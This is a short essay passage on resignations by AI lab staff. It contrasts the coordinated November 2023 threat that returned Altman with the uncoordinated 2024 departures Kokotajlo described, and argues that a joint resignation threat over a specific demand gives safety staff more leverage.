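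The calculation also treats each resignation separately. The employees who won Altman's return in November 2023 had threatened to leave together. Kokotajlo said that the departures of 2024 were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up". A joint threat by safety staff to resign over a specific demand is likely to achieve more than separate departures, and nobody has to leave if the lab agrees.
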